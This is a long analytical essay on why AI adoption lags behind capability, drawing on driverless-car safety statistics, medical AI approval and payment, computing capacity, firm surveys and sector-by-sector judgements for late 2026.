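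The best argument for a short delay is that capable agents might make most reorganisation unnecessary. A new employee needs no special connection to a firm's systems, because she reads the same emails and uses the same programs as everyone else, and asks a colleague when something is unclear. An agent that could do all this could take over one job after another without the organisation having to change. It could telephone the warehouse about a missing delivery, as a clerk does now, and a second agent could check every payment at little cost. The wholesaler would get most of its saving without changing anyone else's habits, but only if the finance director trusted the agents enough to stop having people check their work.

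Firms can also start a new organisation instead of changing an old one. McElheran and colleagues found that young manufacturers lost less from adopting AI and gained more afterwards, and American industry got the most from electric motors when it built new factories. A company that starts out with AI agents has no old routines to undo. If it can undercut established firms, AI can spread through an industry even if those firms never reorganise. This would happen fastest where customers can easily switch suppliers and newcomers need no licence to operate.

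## Regulation, liability and trust in driving and medicine

Companies usually need official approval to run driverless taxis or sell diagnostic software, because errors in these products can injure people. Deployment can also be delayed because the product is too unreliable, nobody has agreed to pay for its errors, or its intended users refuse it. Most of the wait for driverless cars since the 1980s came from making them safe and proving it, and little came from getting approval. In medicine, one tool was still rare in clinics years after it was approved, while others spread through hospitals without approval.

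### Self-driving cars from 1987 to 2026

By 1987, a van built by Ernst Dickmanns's team at a university near Munich could drive itself at up to 96 kilometres an hour. The first tests took place on roads without traffic. In 1995 a later car drove from Munich to Odense in Denmark and back, steering itself for about 95 percent of the distance, but it averaged only about 9 kilometres between system resets. American drivers cover roughly 90 million miles (145 million kilometres) per road death, so a car could drive well most of the time and still be nowhere near safe enough to drive alone.

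In November 2007, six driverless cars finished the Urban Challenge, a race through staged traffic on a closed air base in California. DARPA, the US military's research agency, organised the race, and Brooks recalls that it first made people think such cars might be practical. Google started its project in January 2009, and Brooks rode safely in one of its cars on a California highway in 2012. The project, renamed Waymo, began testing cars with nobody at the wheel near Phoenix in late 2017 and opened a driverless taxi service to the public there in October 2020. The product lag is 33 years from Dickmanns's demonstration, or 13 from the Urban Challenge.

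By September 2026, anyone could hail a driverless Waymo in 14 American cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). The company completed 1.53 million rides in California alone that month, 50 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

Waymo's fleet is still tiny, at roughly 4,000 cars, or about one in 70,000 vehicles on American roads (Stumpf 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Brooks gives the same number for San Francisco alone, but it must be close to the national total, since Bloomberg estimates a little over 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area and 900 in Los Angeles (reproduced in Herger 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*).

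### Why proof takes so many miles

Suppose a car has a probability F of being in a fatal crash in any given mile. The chance that it drives n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that a car's true rate is below F, a company needs a record so long that a car with rate F would have only a 5 percent chance of matching it:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3/F

In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied this formula to human drivers' rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles without a death. They imagined a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, which would cover about 22 million miles a year. The table extends the calculation to more common events.

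| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 2 months |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 4 weeks |

The benchmark rate changes over time. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives 1.34 for 2022, which would lower the first figure to about 224 million miles.

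Even a car with half the death rate of human drivers would probably fail the test for deaths. It would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, so its chance of having none is only about 22 percent. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. To measure the rate to within 20 percent, a company would have to observe about 96 deaths. For a car as safe as a human driver, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the test fleet, and a safer car would take even longer.

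*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions of miles, from RAND and others, rely on a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. That criticism does not apply to the 275 million figure, which comes from an exact formula. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, argues more fundamentally that engineers already have some confidence in a car before they put it on the road, so the useful question is how much each mile adds to that confidence.

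Suppose that after simulations and track tests, engineers are 90 percent sure that their car has half the human death rate, and think there is a 10 percent chance that it has three times the human rate. If the car then drives 50 million miles without a death, they can be 97 percent sure of the lower rate. That distance is less than a fifth of RAND's, but the 97 percent is justified only if they had good reasons for the original 90 percent.

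In practice, evidence on injuries has come first, much as the table predicts. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a comparison covering Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 80 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. By June 2026 the total had reached 270 million miles, and Waymo reported 82 percent fewer injury crashes and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

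These are the company's own calculations, but insurance claims are consistent with them. Research cited in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) found that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92 percent fewer injury claims than the average driver and 90 percent fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people is therefore strong for the roads they use. Quartz (2026) notes that these are all urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, so the record provides little evidence about safety on a snowy country lane. Even with no deaths, 270 million miles would be only about enough to show that the cars also have a lower death rate.

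### Dividing up the delay

The dates allow a rough division of the wait.

| Cause | Period | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving was too hard | 1987–2007 | A reset every 9 kilometres in 1995 |
| Rare situations | 2009–2017 | Google's cars still needed drivers ready to take over |
| Proof of safety | 2017–2020 | Tests without a driver came three years before public service |
| Permits | Up to 17 months in San Francisco | Staff rides from March 2022; approval of paid driverless rides in August 2023 |
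| Building fleets | Since about 2023 | About 4,000 cars in October 2026 |

Finding rare situations and proving safety overlap, because developers use the same miles to discover new problems and measure how often they occur. Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015. At that pace, they would have met a once-in-a-million-miles situation about once every five years. Engineers can simulate such a situation thousands of times, but only once they know about it.

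Narayanan and Kapoor contrast self-driving cars with AlphaZero, which mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. These cars also improve with practice, but a company can't let an unsafe car practise on millions of public roads. *Lab vs. Life* also names the need for field trials as a major cause of the delay.

Permits mattered much less before 2020. Nevada licensed a Google car in May 2012, eight years before the public could ride in a driverless car anywhere. Waymo was running cars in Arizona with nobody at the wheel in 2017 but waited three years to open the service to everyone.

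Since then, permits have become more important. California approved an expansion to 18 counties in August 2026, but in November the state barred driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its American cities. Some of the delay from such a ban may be time needed to fix a real fault, so the whole delay can't be attributed to regulation.

Building cars is a bigger task. Waymo reportedly plans to have 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. Its cars drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At the same mileage per car, it would need about half a million cars to cover 1 percent of American driving.

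Yet something other than a shortage of cars may have held back the service in California that summer. Hubbard reports that 48 percent of Waymo's miles there between July and September had no passenger aboard, up from 41 percent in the previous quarter. The fleet may have grown faster than demand, although preparing new areas and returning to freeways after an earlier pause could also explain the empty miles.

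### An eye test from research to payment

Diabetes can damage the retina before a patient notices, so people with diabetes need regular eye exams, and many miss them. The program IDx-DR looks for this damage in photographs of the eye. In 2008 the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff and his colleagues published a test of an automatic detector on a large group of patients. In 2016 they published a deep-learning version that raised far fewer false alarms than their earlier program.

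In a later trial with 900 patients in ten primary-care clinics, the program caught 87 percent of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91 percent of those without it. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, authorised it as the first AI system to make such a diagnosis without a doctor reading the image.

Payment took longer than authorisation. American doctors got a billing code for this kind of exam in January 2021, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, set a national price from 2022. Authorisation came about a year and a half after the 2016 paper, and the national price came nearly four years after that. Counting from 2008 instead, authorisation took ten years.

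AI exams for diabetic eye disease were still rare in mid-2023. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, searched a large claims database up to that point and found only about 15,000 of them. The database misses some patients, but the number is small given that tens of millions of Americans have diabetes. Regulators had permitted the exams five years earlier, so a lack of permission can't explain the low numbers. A clinic also has to buy a camera, train someone to use it and arrange appointments for the patients it flags.

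### Evidence and rules that loosen the constraint

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this procedure or to one in which AI software scored each image for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the others. Interim results in 2023 showed that the AI procedure cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

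The full results appeared in The Lancet in January 2026. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al.) reported that screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial only had to show that AI was not appreciably worse on this measure.

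This evidence took nearly five years to gather, partly because researchers had to follow the women for two years to count the cancers that screening had missed. A better model could not have shortened that wait. Software can also change during a long trial. A generative model can change daily, so the tool being tested may be different by the time the trial ends (Stanford Medicine, 2025). Hospitals can keep the tested version and give up later improvements, or adopt a new version with less evidence behind it.

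Utah has tried to loosen the rules in stages instead. A pilot that began on 5 October 2026 lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions on the next 400 after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

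The formula used for driverless cars also applies to these stages. If physicians find no serious error among the first 100 patients, they can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 3 percent. After 500 patients without one, the limit falls to 0.6 percent, or one in 167. That may be good enough for acne cream, but it is far too high for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose. Staged oversight can therefore move quickly when a single mistake does little damage. For dangerous treatments, as with RAND's test fleet, showing that serious errors are rare enough would take a very large amount of testing.

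### Permission, liability and trust

Legal permission, liability for errors and users' trust can each delay a product even when the other two do not. Some products face only some of these barriers. For example, Epic, which sells medical-records software, offers a program that warns doctors of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, 170 hospitals and care providers had adopted the program since 2017 without any FDA review.

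Epic's sepsis prediction tool had looked accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and swamped doctors with false alerts. Narayanan and Kapoor trace part of the failure to one input, whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In past records this predicted sepsis very well, but only because a doctor had already suspected an infection. The tool needed no approval, and doctors remained responsible for their patients, so patients were protected mainly by their doctors' scepticism.

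Liability has been easier to settle where the machine clearly makes the decision. The maker of IDx-DR accepted responsibility for the program's diagnoses. A driverless taxi has no driver to blame, so claims fall mainly on the company and its insurers. They still have to price the risk in a city where the cars have no history, and actuaries have a standard formula for cases like this:

expected claims = Z × the company's own record + (1 − Z) × the benchmark

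Z is a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with experience. When a self-driving fleet has driven few miles, the insurer charges roughly what it would for human drivers, and a good record gradually lowers the price. Waymo has partnered with the insurer Allianz Partners ahead of its planned launches in London and Munich. Liability is harder to settle when a doctor works with an AI system, because following a wrong recommendation or overruling a correct one could lead to a lawsuit.

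Distrust can be a reasonable response to a bad product. A nurse who ignores the sepsis tool because most of its alerts are false is using evidence well. Californian regulators also used evidence well in October 2023, when they suspended the permits of Waymo's rival Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit.

Other distrust persists despite strong evidence against it. In an American Automobile Association survey in early 2025, about six in ten US drivers said they were afraid to ride in a self-driving car, although Waymo's injury record was already much better than that of human drivers. Some of this fear was reasonable, because the question covered every company's cars and every kind of road. Refusing a short Waymo ride across Phoenix on safety grounds is harder to justify for someone who knows the company's record.

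Sceptics whose distrust is justified can usually name evidence that would change their mind. For example, a screening programme might want results from its own patients before it copies Sweden, whereas a programme with unjustified distrust would reject AI whatever a trial found. A more reliable model removes the reason for justified distrust but may do little about unjustified distrust, which tends to fade with familiarity. Fear has so far not stopped Waymo from finding passengers for a fleet of 4,000 cars.

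### Does safety itself limit adoption?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety strongly limits how fast AI can spread wherever errors have serious consequences, and they expect slow adoption to remain normal in those areas. Developers can't anticipate every condition in which a complex model will work, and regulators such as the FDA enforce caution. On this view, faster AI research would not speed up adoption much, because the delay comes from testing systems in real-world conditions.

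Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence is the history of self-driving cars. Waymo moved cautiously and now leads the American market. Uber sold its self-driving unit after a test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise never recovered from losing its permits. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped cause these outcomes. If so, companies that rush are at a disadvantage in the market itself.

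Their other main evidence is weaker. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit another crime or mistreat a child. Most of these rely on decades-old statistical methods, and none uses a modern method such as the transformer. Safety may be one reason agencies use older methods, but newer ones also tend to predict individual outcomes little better than simple formulas, and an agency has no reason to pay for a complicated model that barely improves its predictions.

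In radiology, too, part of the delay may have nothing to do with AI being unsafe. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Narayanan's slides show that forecasters still expect the profession to grow for decades, apparently not because radiologists do anything better than AI.

Fast adoption of risky tools is a more direct challenge. The sepsis program reached 170 hospitals and care providers before independent researchers showed how badly it worked. Straight Arrow News' *Move fast and heal things?* reports that AI tools face a much less rigorous approval process than new drugs and that many need no trial of their accuracy. Stanford Medicine notes that a mental-health chatbot can reach millions of people without its maker proving anything. Tesla has sold driver-assistance software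 for far more cars than Waymo has run, on the condition that the human driver stays responsible.

With most of these products, a person officially makes the decision. The sepsis tool only issues warnings, the chatbot only responds to users, and Tesla's driver is supposed to watch the road. A company that calls its system an assistant can avoid the permit and much of the liability, even if users come to rely on the system heavily. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that people who must approve every decision can start approving them without real scrutiny. If that happens, a tool can become safety-critical in practice without meeting the rules for safety-critical tools.

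The general claim that danger slows adoption is hardest to defend for military use, which Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude. In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, the US military used Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) cites press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

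Whoever was at fault, the stakes did not keep the system out of use. Armies don't need a civilian regulator's approval, the people they endanger can rarely sue, and commanders may fear losing to a faster enemy more than they fear the machine's mistakes. Waymo, by contrast, needs permits, pays for its crashes, and can lose customers to other taxis.

Danger therefore slows adoption mainly when those who deploy a system also face the consequences of its failures. We can infer little from this about deliberate misuse, because criminals need neither permits nor insurance. Narayanan and Kapoor treat misuse separately in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and base only their argument about jobs on slow diffusion.

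## Computing capacity, and which constraint binds in which sector

Running an AI model takes computers, whether or not its use needs a regulator's permission. A shortage of computers can delay deployment even where a firm has reorganised its work and its staff trust the model. It mainly affects people who run AI agents for many hours a day. Most firms that don't use AI were held back by an earlier obstacle.

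### Training once, serving every day

Training a model is a single job that occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. The company can then copy the finished model for almost nothing, but serving it to users takes chip time for every answer, so the cost grows with use. When requests exceed capacity, the company has to raise its price, cap each customer's use, answer more slowly or pass some requests to a smaller model.

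Chips can run out of memory before they run out of processing power. To answer quickly, they have to hold the model in fast memory, along with working data for the text accumulated in each user's session. Suppose a rack of 72 chips has 13 terabytes of fast memory and the model takes up 1 terabyte. If each agent on a long task needs 10 gigabytes, the rack has room for (13 − 1) / 0.01 = 1,200 agents, or about 17 per chip. If each agent keeps twice as much text in memory, the rack has room for only 600, however fast its processors are.

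In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that a chip factory typically takes three to five years to build. They still think the computing power used for the largest training runs can keep growing at its current rate until 2030 if investment continues. One of their reasons is that a single company may own 10 to 40 percent of the world's data-centre AI chips, so it can find enough for a big training run by taking a larger share. That helps much less with deployment, because AI companies as a group can't serve more users by taking chips from one another.

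### Shortages, prices and limits

Parts, as well as factories, can be in short supply. Bengio and colleagues note that supply-chain shortages sometimes delay important chip components. The largest AI companies can probably outbid other buyers, so a shortage would mainly raise their costs rather than leave them without parts.

Small and medium-sized firms have fewer options, and the safety report lists a lack of computing infrastructure among their obstacles to adopting AI. A firm that rents AI over the internet avoids most of this problem, but it has to accept the supplier's prices and limits.

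Data centres also need power and sites. By 2030 the largest training runs may each need 4 to 16 gigawatts. Bengio and colleagues expect American power projects to support runs of about 10 gigawatts, so they doubt that energy will stop computing capacity from growing this decade. If a town refuses a data centre, the developer can try elsewhere, so local opposition would matter mainly if it spread to most places with spare power.

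What a firm pays also depends on which model it chooses. Suppose a weaker model passes 65 percent of the tasks on a coding test and a stronger one passes 85 percent, but the weaker model costs a tenth as much to run, so it costs about 13 percent as much per task passed. If a firm can find failures cheaply, for example by running automatic tests, it can get far more work from the same budget with the weaker model, but if it has to pay experts to find them, it may be better off with the stronger one.

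Companies also ration use directly. In August 2025 Anthropic set weekly limits on its subscribers' use, aimed largely at people who ran its coding agent almost nonstop. Someone who asks a chatbot a few questions a day would never reach such a limit.

### How much work can a gigawatt support?

A rough calculation shows why heavy users run into limits first. It assumes a data centre that draws one gigawatt, slightly less than OpenAI's planned Stargate site. Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

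| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Power per AI chip, including cooling and networking | 2 kilowatts |
| Share of chips that serve customers | 40% |
| Tokens a serving chip writes per second, for all its users together | 500 |
| Tokens a working agent writes per second | 50 |
| Average share of serving capacity in use | 60% |

One gigawatt then runs 500,000 chips, of which 200,000 serve customers. Each can support ten agents at once, so

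agent-hours per year = 200,000 × 10 × 0.6 × 8,760 ≈ 10.5 billion

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. Americans work roughly 280 billion hours a year, so the site would supply agent time equal to just under 4 percent of that. An hour of agent time may accomplish several hours of human work, or none.

Most of these assumptions are round numbers. The 40 percent reflects Bengio and colleagues' statement that research and development takes most of AI companies' spending on computing. The speed of each chip is the least certain assumption, because it depends on model size and text length. The site would supply about 2 billion agent-hours at 100 tokens a second and 42 billion at 2,000.

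The difference between light and heavy use is larger than this uncertainty. The senior executives surveyed in *Firm Data on AI* used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If the model is generating output for a tenth of that time, each executive needs about 8 hours of serving a year. An agent that runs continuously for eight hours a day, 230 days a year, needs 1,840 hours, more than 200 times as much. Giving one such agent to each of the roughly 72 million Americans who already use generative AI at work would require about 13 of these one-gigawatt sites.

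Forecasters surveyed for the safety report expected AI to use 7.4 percent of US electricity by the end of 2030. At today's total consumption, that is about 35 gigawatts, enough on the same assumptions to run slightly more than one full-time agent per American worker. Better chips and smaller models would let the same power run more agents, but demand from customers abroad and from workers who want ten agents each would use up that capacity.

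Prices also suggest that scarce capacity does more to limit how many agents firms can run than to stop firms from wanting them. At an assumed $25 per million tokens, an agent that writes 50 tokens a second costs $4.50 an hour, excluding the cost of the text it reads. GitHub's $120,000 bill for its rewrite would have paid for about ten such agents running day and night for three and a half months. The typical company in PYMNTS's spending figures spent less than about $12 per employee in July 2026, which would buy under three hours. The top 1 percent spent $7,400 per employee, enough to run two agents for each employee all month. Even at twice the price, an agent that could take over a whole job would cost less than most American workers.

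### In sequence or in parallel

Approval, integration and capacity can each take years, and the total delay depends on whether they overlap. Suppose a medical product needs three years for approval, two for integration and one for capacity. The delay is six years if each step waits for the one before, but only the three years needed for approval if all three start together.

| Change | In sequence | In parallel | Approval first, then the other two together |
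|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 years | 3 years | 5 years |
| Approval takes half as long | 4.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Integration takes half as long | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Capacity takes half as long | 5.5 | 3 | 5 |

Saving a year on any step brings deployment a year closer if the steps run in sequence. If they run in parallel, only shortening the longest step helps, and only until another step takes longer. Halving approval time then saves one year instead of one and a half, and faster integration saves nothing.

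Whether the steps overlap or run in sequence depends largely on who is willing to pay for early preparation. Data-centre companies build before they know which products will use the capacity, so construction usually overlaps with the other steps. A hospital has little reason to retrain its staff for a device that the regulator may reject, so integration tends to wait for approval, as in the last column. A more predictable regulator could therefore shorten the total delay even if approval took just as long. If hospitals were confident enough to prepare during the three years of approval, the delay would fall from five years to three.

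Firms also spend time deciding. In *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a survey by the British government's technology department, 71 percent of firms that had adopted AI said they had considered it for about a year first. Firms answered in whole years, so many may have waited only a few months. But most had adopted text tools that people can try in an afternoon, and they would probably take longer to decide on changing a whole process.

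### What firms give as their reasons

Firms without AI give different reasons for not using it in American and European surveys, and much of the difference arises because the surveys put the question to different groups of firms. In the United States, most firms without AI say it does not apply to them. In Europe, hardly any say it isn't useful, and the most common reason is a lack of expertise.

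The US Census Bureau asked only firms that did not expect to use AI in the following six months for their reasons, and each firm could choose several. These firms made up 56 percent of American firms between November 2025 and February 2026. Another 22 percent were unsure, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. About 10 percent of the firms the Bureau contacted responded, but Bonney and colleagues note that this still gave a sample of around 117,000 businesses.

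Nationally, 61.6 percent chose "not applicable" (Poets & Quants, 2026). The fullest breakdown is for North Carolina, which resembles the country on the survey's other main measures. Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* reports that 63 percent there chose "not applicable", 22 percent a lack of knowledge about AI, 22 percent privacy or security, and 7 percent cost. Figures from the NC Department of Commerce show that 13 percent thought the technology too immature.

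Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, reports reasons for not using AI only for firms that had considered it. In 2025 these firms made up 11 percent of firms with at least ten staff. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to Bulgaria's chamber of commerce, shows how much the results change depending on which firms the percentages are based on. The table gives the European survey's results on two bases, alongside the American survey's results.

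| Reason | North Carolina firms with no plans for AI | EU firms that considered AI and do not use it | All EU firms with 50–249 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not applicable, or not useful | 63% | 18% | 2% |
| Lack of knowledge (US) or expertise (EU) | 22% | 70% | 11% |
| Privacy, security or data protection | 22% | 53% | 8% |

The last column comes from *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026). The 2 percent is weaker evidence that European companies see AI's value than Markeviciute suggests, because roughly 69 percent of EU firms with ten or more staff could not select "not useful" or any other answer. These firms had neither used AI in 2025 nor considered it, while about 20 percent had used it and 11 percent had considered it without using it. Many of the 69 percent would probably have told the Census Bureau that AI was not applicable.

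British results lie between the two. In June 2026, 41 percent of firms with at least ten staff told the UK's Office for National Statistics that nothing had prevented or delayed their adoption of AI in the past three months. Lack of expertise was a leading barrier among the rest, and reached about 18 percent in firms with 100 to 249 staff. Cost affected 7 to 14 percent of firms, depending on their size, and few named regulation. But in DSIT's survey, which included smaller firms, 51 percent did not see AI as relevant to them.

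Cost is a minor reason in most of these surveys, and in Canada it is becoming less common. According to Statistics Canada's *Analysis on expected use of artificial intelligence by businesses in Canada* (2025), the share of all firms that called AI too expensive fell from 6.1 to 4.7 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2025, while the share that lacked skilled workers doubled to 4.6 percent. If a shortage of computing capacity were keeping ordinary firms from starting with AI, they would probably notice it as a high price or a product they couldn't get, and few firms report either.

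### What "not applicable" can hide

"Not applicable" can't be literally true of most of the firms that choose it. Nearly every business writes emails, quotes and invoices, and 85 percent of American firms whose employees use generative AI use it for writing or editing. Some firms are still right that AI has little to offer them. A three-person roofing company, for example, may write so few documents that a better way to write them is worth almost nothing.

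An owner who doesn't know what AI can do can't easily judge whether it applies to their business. In DSIT's interviews, some businesses thought AI irrelevant to their sector and struggled to imagine using it in their daily work. Others who say AI doesn't apply may mean that it would help, but not enough to justify the trouble. That trouble is an integration cost, even if the owner doesn't see it that way. Kristina McElheran, who led the studies of American factories, told MIT Sloan that inertia and adjustment costs may be the biggest barriers to AI, as they were for word processors and double-entry bookkeeping.

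Employees sometimes find a use for AI before their employer does. In Britain, 55 percent of working people used AI for work or education in mid-2026, while 35 percent of firms with at least ten staff used it, according to the ONS. An employer who sees no use for AI may not know that staff are using it on their own phones.

A firm that has never considered using AI can't report that messy records, legal concerns or the price of the best model stopped it. Surveys of non-adopters therefore tend to identify the first obstacle, which may delay adoption for much less time than later ones. European firms that did consider AI cited lack of expertise, legal uncertainty and data protection as obstacles far more often than they said AI wasn't useful.

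Adopters can also put off integration, the hardest step. In the Census data that Tabarrok reports, 64 percent of firms using AI had made no changes to the business to use it. Only 15 percent had trained existing staff, and another 15 percent had built new workflows. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of adopters used AI in no more than three business functions, and only 10 percent of the British adopters that ONS surveyed used it extensively. Most of these firms have started using AI without the integration that large savings require, so counting them as past that barrier would make integration look faster than it is.

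Firms also seem better at forecasting their use of AI than at explaining it. In late 2025, just over 20 percent of American firms expected to use AI within six months, and about 21 percent did. But TechInformed reports, citing a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, that early adopters' reasons for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries. Reasons for rejecting AI, which the finding doesn't cover, are probably no more reliable, since they come from people who have thought about it less.

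### Coding and diagnosis

Software and medicine are near opposite ends of the range of deployment lags. Bengio and colleagues report that developers widely adopted coding assistants within one to four years of release. Diagnostic systems that match human accuracy in research often need three to five more years for approval, integration into clinics and training of doctors.

The interval for coding starts from a product's release, while the one for diagnosis starts from a research result. This makes little difference if the research result for coding is the model behind GitHub's Copilot, which OpenAI described in a paper at about the time of Copilot's preview. If the count starts from the transformer paper of 2017, the lag for coding becomes five to eight years, no shorter than the lag for diagnosis. The fairest comparison starts when a system first does the job well in tests, and on that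 basis coding spread faster. Three to five years may be optimistic for medicine, since American clinics still rarely used AI eye exams five years after the first authorisation.

Coding agents seem to be spreading quickly, as coding assistants did. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, found fast and broad adoption, including by important organisations. A small share of projects used agents for a very high proportion of their changes. The researchers suspect they missed many AI-assisted changes, so actual use is probably higher. However, GitHub projects may not represent software written inside banks or factories.

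A programmer can start using an agent without approval from a regulator or another department, test its work automatically and undo a mistake in seconds. A clinic needs an authorised product, a way to get paid and someone to treat the patients the product flags, and a missed disease may go undetected for years. These differences explain more of the gap in adoption than model quality does. Better models will therefore probably speed up coding more than diagnosis, unless they also shorten trials or lead regulators to accept other kinds of evidence.

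### A judgement for each sector

Across the economy, integration is probably the largest constraint, if it includes finding a worthwhile use. Proof and approval are larger constraints where errors can injure people. The table gives a judgement for late 2026.

| Sector | Main constraint now | Likely next constraint | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Checking and testing what agents write | Computing capacity | Strong that adoption is fast; moderate on what limits it |
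| Finance and professional services | Integration, especially records and checking | Liability for errors | Moderate: large surveys, but little on why use stays shallow |
| Factories | Integration with old equipment and routines | Cost of adapting AI to small tasks | Moderate: good data, mostly from before ChatGPT |
| Medical diagnosis | Proof, then payment and clinic routines, largely in sequence | Liability shared with doctors | Moderate: a few well-documented products |
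| Driverless taxis | Building fleets and opening new areas | Proof of safety on unfamiliar roads | Strong on the past; weak on the next few years |
| Construction, retail and small firms | No use that owners think worth the trouble | Skills | Weak: relies mostly on stated reasons |

The evidence about what limits AI use is weakest for the businesses that use it least. Among British firms with at least ten staff, 13 percent of those in construction used AI in June 2026, compared with 58 percent in information and communication. In the United States, use by firms with fewer than 20 employees did not change significantly between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. Free chatbots had been available to all of these firms for three years, so neither price nor permission is a likely explanation. Owners may be overlooking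 good uses, or they may be correctly judging that there are few. It would take trials to find out, for example by giving some small firms help with AI and comparing them with others.

Computing capacity is not the main constraint in any of these sectors, but this could change quickly. If agents learn to take over whole jobs without firms having to reorganise, integration will take less time while demand for computing to run AI models rises a hundredfold or more. Data centres and chip factories could not keep up with that, so prices or usage limits would determine which firms got the agents first.

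## Whether slow adoption slows AI progress itself

A shop or a building firm may take years to find a use for AI, but a company that develops AI can use a new model as soon as it is trained. Whether slow adoption elsewhere also slows AI progress depends on what developers need to improve their models. If they have to learn from widespread use, slow adoption delays better models as well as their effects. If they mainly need researchers, computers and money, capabilities could advance quickly while most of the economy barely changes.

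### The argument from learning by use

The case for a strong link runs as follows:

1. At many valuable kinds of work, AI can improve only by learning from real use.
2. Real use spreads slowly, and better models do little to speed it up.
3. AI's abilities at such work will therefore improve slowly, and not just its effects.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the contrast between AlphaZero, which could learn chess in the laboratory, and self-driving cars, which need experience in real traffic. Much professional work is closer to driving. Firms rarely write down how they keep difficult clients, and an adviser may not find out for years whether a recommendation was good. If published text doesn't contain this knowledge, a developer has to let people use the system, see where it fails and improve it.

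Programming and mathematics are closer to chess, because a computer can check many answers automatically. A developer can therefore generate millions of practice problems without having any customers.

Deep use spreads slowly, but learning may not require it across the whole economy. With only a tiny fleet, Waymo got its cars to injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. A popular chatbot gathers experience much faster. If 100 million people each give it one task a day, a problem that arises once in a million tasks will come up about 100 times a day.

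The developer learns little from those cases unless it finds out whether the answers worked, and most users never report back. A few close partners can supply some of this feedback. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor mention OpenAI engineers who work with the machinery maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on personalised advice about applying pesticides. The argument that slow adoption slows AI progress is therefore strongest where results are slow to appear and customers' situations differ.

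Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems themselves, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. They therefore pay little attention to recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps to build a better one. They believe that outside bottlenecks to both building and deploying powerful AI would stop this process from producing superintelligence.

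The claim is more convincing about deploying AI than about building it. An outdated control tower doesn't slow research at an AI company. The external limits on building AI include chips, electricity and money, and a better design can ease some of these by getting more out of the same chips. Narayanan and Kapoor also say many limits *should* be external, so part of their claim is a recommendation that societies keep control over how they use AI.

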